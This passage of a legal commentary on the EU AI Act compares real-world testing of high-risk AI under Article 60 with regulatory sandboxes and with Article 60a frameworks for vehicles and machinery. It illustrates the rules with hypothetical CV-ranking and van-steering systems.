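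Statewatch says these authorities are underfunded and therefore doubts that they can supervise police properly. It also objects that they will have to take extra steps to obtain information, because police tests are registered without a summary of the testing plan. This is a less serious problem than the lack of funds, because the authority that approves a test already has the full plan.

Deleting the data also makes it hard for the subject and the authority to check what the system did. Police could at least announce the place and dates of a test once it is over, when publicity can no longer interfere with it. Article 60 does not require this, but a notice would give people a reason to complain while the authority still has the plan and the reported outcomes.

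## How Article 60 compares with sandboxes and with Article 60a

The CV company could also apply to an AI regulatory sandbox. An authority would agree on a plan with the company, advise it during development and testing, and write a report at the end. Under Article 60, the company may start its test without speaking to an official, and nobody has to help it.

A sandbox may not be open in time for a test in April 2027. The Act originally required every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026, but the European Union moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. Countries can still open a sandbox earlier or run one jointly. Article 58 gives authorities three months to decide on an application. If the company's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the company applies at once, it may not get a decision until 2 November 2027, a month before the high-risk requirements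 begin to apply to hiring tools.

### What a sandbox adds

The main benefit of a sandbox is advice. Article 57 requires the authority to tell participants what it expects and how to meet the Act's requirements. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a process for examining new and complex legal questions before a product reaches the market. Most technical standards are still missing, so the CV company could ask how many bad rankings recruiters must catch for their oversight to count as effective.

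Sandboxes in other fields often offer more than advice. In finance, a sandbox may let a firm serve customers without the licence it would otherwise need. The AI Act requires no licence for most high-risk systems, so a sandbox has little to waive. The barrier for the CV company is the conformity assessment it must complete before first supplying its system. A real-world test removes that barrier, inside or outside a sandbox.

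Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection matters little while the system stays in the laboratory, since most of the duties that carry fines begin only when a system goes on the market. It matters more in a real-world test. From December 2027, a test outside a sandbox could become an unlawful launch if the company misses one of the conditions for testing because it followed bad advice from the authority. In a sandbox, the company should not be fined for that mistake, though it would still be liable for any damage to applicants.

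Article 57(12) extends the protection to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the system and gave guidance. For the CV company, the obvious example is the GDPR, which applies as soon as the company processes a real CV. But it is doubtful that the AI Act can stop a data protection authority from imposing a fine, because under Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, the Act does not affect the GDPR, with exceptions for Articles 4a and 59 but not for Article 57.

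Article 59 gives some sandbox participants a further advantage by letting them reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as health or transport, and other data must be insufficient. A developer of tumour software might be able to use a hospital's old scans, but a private employer's old CVs are unlikely to qualify.

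The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) noted in its comments on the Commission's draft sandbox rules that other systems have no such special regime. It asked the Commission to add a recital stating that participants still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The adopted recitals do not include that statement. Participants need a legal basis regardless, but a small firm could easily assume that an authority's agreement to the sandbox plan also covers the firm's use of personal data.

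### The exit report

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. If asked, it also gives the provider written proof of the activities the provider successfully completed. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the outside assessors that some products need, must take both documents positively into account and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

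The documents are not a certificate. The Commission adopted the detailed sandbox rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. According to the regulation's recitals, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system and creates no presumption that it conforms to the Act. Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, reproduces the recitals in *KI-forordningen* (2026).

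An exit report is therefore most useful to a provider that has to show someone else that its system complies. The maker of the tumour software can give it to a notified body. The CV company assesses its own tool, so the report matters mainly if an authority investigates later or a customer asks for evidence.

The public may never see the report because, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Act allows publication on the EU's information platform only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree. The Commission's draft had a second clause on publishing reports or their key findings, and the EDPS asked whether it was meant for cases where the participant refuses. Recital 22 of the adopted regulation favours sharing results but does not answer that question.

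Authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or at least abstracts of those reports. Article 60 has no equivalent requirement. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists better policymaking among the benefits of sandboxes, along with compliant products for innovators and safer products for consumers. A test under Article 60 contributes much less to policymaking, because the authority may learn only what the provider puts in its final notice.

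### Who gets in

Any provider that meets the conditions can use Article 60, whereas authorities can reject applicants to a sandbox. Under recital 14 of the implementing regulation, they may consider their own capacity, the novelty of the system, its benefit to the public and how much regulators would learn from the project. The provider of a CV tool that resembles many others may struggle to show novelty, although new ways of complying with the law also count as innovative under the recital. Rejected applicants can appeal.

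Under the draft, authorities also had to consider whether a project was economically viable. The EDPS objected that authorities might be unable to assess this and that the Act does not mention it. The adopted recitals do not mention it either. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while the authority may charge larger companies its actual costs.

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the main challenges for sandboxes. Article 60 makes it harder to attract providers. A provider that believes its system nearly complies can file a testing plan and, in many countries, start testing a month later. It has little reason to wait for a sandbox place unless it needs the advice. A sandbox makes more sense for a provider that does not yet know what compliance requires.

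| | Article 60 | Sandbox (Articles 57 and 58) | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible systems | High-risk systems under Annex III or Section A of Annex I | Innovative systems that the authority selects; Section B products only once their own laws contain the high-risk requirements | High-risk systems in Section B products, in countries with a framework |
| Who approves | Market surveillance authority; silence can count as approval | Competent authority, by agreeing a sandbox plan | Competent or sectoral authority, by agreeing a testing plan |
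| Duration | Six months, plus up to six more | As the plan provides; the authority may waive the six-month limit for real-world tests | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Consent | Required, except in some police tests | The same for real-world tests of high-risk systems | The same as under Article 60 |
| Registration in the EU database | Required; critical infrastructure goes in a national register | The same for real-world tests of high-risk systems | Not required by the Act |
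| Reversible outputs | Required | The same for real-world tests of high-risk systems | Not required by the Act |
| Fines | No special protection | None under the Act for those who follow the plan, terms and guidance in good faith | No special protection in the Act |
| What the provider holds at the end | Its own results | An exit report and, on request, written proof | Its own results, plus anything the framework provides |

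### Testing on real people inside a sandbox

Article 57(5) allows a sandbox project to include real-world testing under the authority's supervision. Article 58(4) then requires the authority to agree the terms of the test with the participant, in particular the safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. The authority's silence cannot replace that agreement, so Article 60's 30-day rule on tacit approval has no obvious role here.

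The 2024 text left it unclear whether a real-world test in a sandbox also had to meet the conditions of Article 60. The better reading is that it did, except where authorities could depart from two of them. Article 76(2), as enacted, requires market surveillance authorities to verify compliance with Article 60 when they supervise real-world testing in a sandbox, and lets them depart from points (f) and (g) of Article 60(4). That permission would be pointless if none of the conditions applied. However, two other provisions suggest that a sandbox test needs to satisfy only Article 57. Article 60 covers testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes", and the Act's definition requires a real-world test to meet the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60.

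On that reading, a company cannot use a sandbox to avoid asking for consent. The CV company would still have to inform its applicants, register the test and make sure recruiters could reverse the tool's rankings.

Point (f) sets the time limit. Waiving it could help the CV company find out whether the people its tool ranked highly were still in their jobs 18 months later, which it could not learn from a test under Article 60 alone.

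Point (g) requires appropriate protection for subjects who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and it is hard to see why anyone should waive it. Suppose a company tests its exam-grading system in a sandbox and some of the pupils have dyslexia. Read literally, Article 76(2) would let the authority waive this requirement, but Article 58(4) would still oblige it to agree on appropriate safeguards. The sensible reading is that the authority may replace the general duty with specific measures, such as having a teacher mark those pupils' papers separately.

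### What the 2026 rules settled

Before the Omnibus, a provider could not tell whether a real-world test in a sandbox needed one plan or two. The amended Article 57(5) resolves this by requiring the sandbox plan to incorporate the real-world testing plan. It also supports the view that Article 60 applies inside a sandbox, because it describes the testing plan as the one "referred to in Articles 60 and 60a". But the definition still uses "or", so the drafting remains inconsistent.

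The Omnibus also clarified that data protection authorities must be involved in a sandbox when a system processes personal data, and other regulators when a project falls within their remit. The EDPS had wanted the implementing rules to spell out how sandbox authorities should consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The adopted recital 11 partly addresses this by stating that those bodies should be associated "as appropriate".

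Article 60 imposes no such duty. If the CV company tests outside a sandbox, the data protection authority may not hear about the test, even though it can fine the company for misusing the CVs. A careful provider would contact that authority itself.

Article 60 leaves open which authority is in charge when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model. A sandbox may settle this, because the Omnibus allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises and to act there in place of the national authority.

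The Act does not explain whether the maker of a system that is not high-risk, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot, can test it in the real world outside a sandbox without the test being treated as a launch. This matters little in practice, because the maker needs no conformity assessment. It can put the chatbot on the market and comply with whatever lighter duties apply, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

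### Article 60a: vehicles, aircraft and machinery

AI in Section B products cannot be tested under Article 60 or, for now, in a sandbox. Under Article 2(2), the sandbox rules apply to these products only once their sectoral laws contain the high-risk requirements. For machinery, the Commission must add those requirements through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, machinery makers depend on Article 60a.

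In November 2025, the Commission proposed allowing such testing through voluntary written agreements between itself and interested member states. Under the final Article 60a, a member state may adopt a framework alone or with others. It must notify the Commission before implementing the framework but does not need the Commission's agreement. A willing government can therefore move faster, but a company testing a delivery van near a border may find different rules on the other side, or no framework at all.

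artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a* requires every framework to ensure, at a minimum, compliance with Article 60(2) and (3), points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4), and Article 60(5) to (9). These provisions cover consent, the time limit, oversight by qualified people, protection of vulnerable subjects, incident reporting, inspections and liability. The list omits points (a) to (c) and (k) of Article 60(4).

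Points (a) and (b) cover the submission and approval of the plan. Article 60a instead requires the provider and the authority to agree on a testing plan. An authority that never answers has not agreed, so Article 60a gives no basis for approval by silence. This is stricter than Article 60, which is reasonable for a test that puts a two-tonne van on a public road.

Article 60a leaves out point (c), which requires registration, so the EU database will not necessarily contain these tests. But Article 60a does import the consent rules, which require the provider to give each subject the test's EU-wide identification number, and an unregistered test has no such number. A framework could solve this with a national reference number.

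### When nobody can reverse the output

Point (k) requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs, which is much easier with a ranking of CVs than with a moving vehicle. Suppose a company tests software that steers a van around obstacles. A safety driver can take the wheel and disregard what the software does next, but nobody can reverse a swerve that has already hit a cyclist. If point (k) applied strictly, the company could hardly test the software on an open road.

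The people around the van therefore depend on measures that prevent harm. The company still needs qualified people to oversee the test, which for a van should mean a trained driver with working controls, and the rules on serious incidents still apply. Every framework must also ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so a government could require low speeds, closed roads at first, or a second person in the vehicle.

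A government could also restore point (k) where it makes sense. For example, an engineer can reverse the recommendations of software that decides when a train needs maintenance, so there is no good reason to exempt that software just because it belongs to the same legal category as the van.

A framework should also state who can stop a test. Article 60a carries over the authority's powers to demand information and make inspections, but not Article 76(3), which allows a market surveillance authority to suspend or end a test. Governments could add that power under the general requirement of "effective governance and accountability arrangements". Without it, an inspector who finds a dangerous test might have to look to traffic or product law for the authority to stop it.

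On a public road, the safety driver and any passengers can consent to the test, but the company cannot ask every pedestrian the van's cameras detect. If "subject" means everyone whose data a system analyses, Article 60a could never support a test on an ordinary street. That is an argument against this wider meaning, at least for vehicles. A court might treat emotion-recognition cameras in a shopping centre differently, because they exist to assess shoppers, while the van detects pedestrians only to avoid them.

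### How far sector law gives way

Article 60a(6) requires a test to comply with the law that governs the product, such as the rules on vehicles or aircraft. It adds that those requirements do not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". The second sentence appears to set aside some of the safety rules that the first keeps in force. If vehicle law required full approval before the van could use a public road with the new software, the company could argue that the requirement must not apply because it would prevent the test.

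The maker of a medical device cannot make this argument, because Article 60 leaves other laws on testing intact. Manufacturers of cars and aircraft may therefore gain more legal freedom from Article 60a than a medical device company gains from Article 60, even though cars and aircraft can kill bystanders. How much more freedom they gain depends on what counts as "necessary". Authorities should read the word narrowly, because a rule that only makes a test slower or more expensive does not prevent it.

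In a country with a framework, the authorities responsible for roads, railways and other infrastructure must also cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including procedural ones that block access. A tunnel operator could still insist on a night-time closure for safety, but it should not leave a request unanswered for months.

Governments have been able to adopt frameworks since 2 August 2026, the date that Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives for the new testing provisions. Article 60a sets no deadline for adopting one and does not require the Commission to publish notifications. A manufacturer planning a test should ask the national authority for its sector whether a framework exists and whether the government has notified the Commission of it, because a framework may not take effect before notification.
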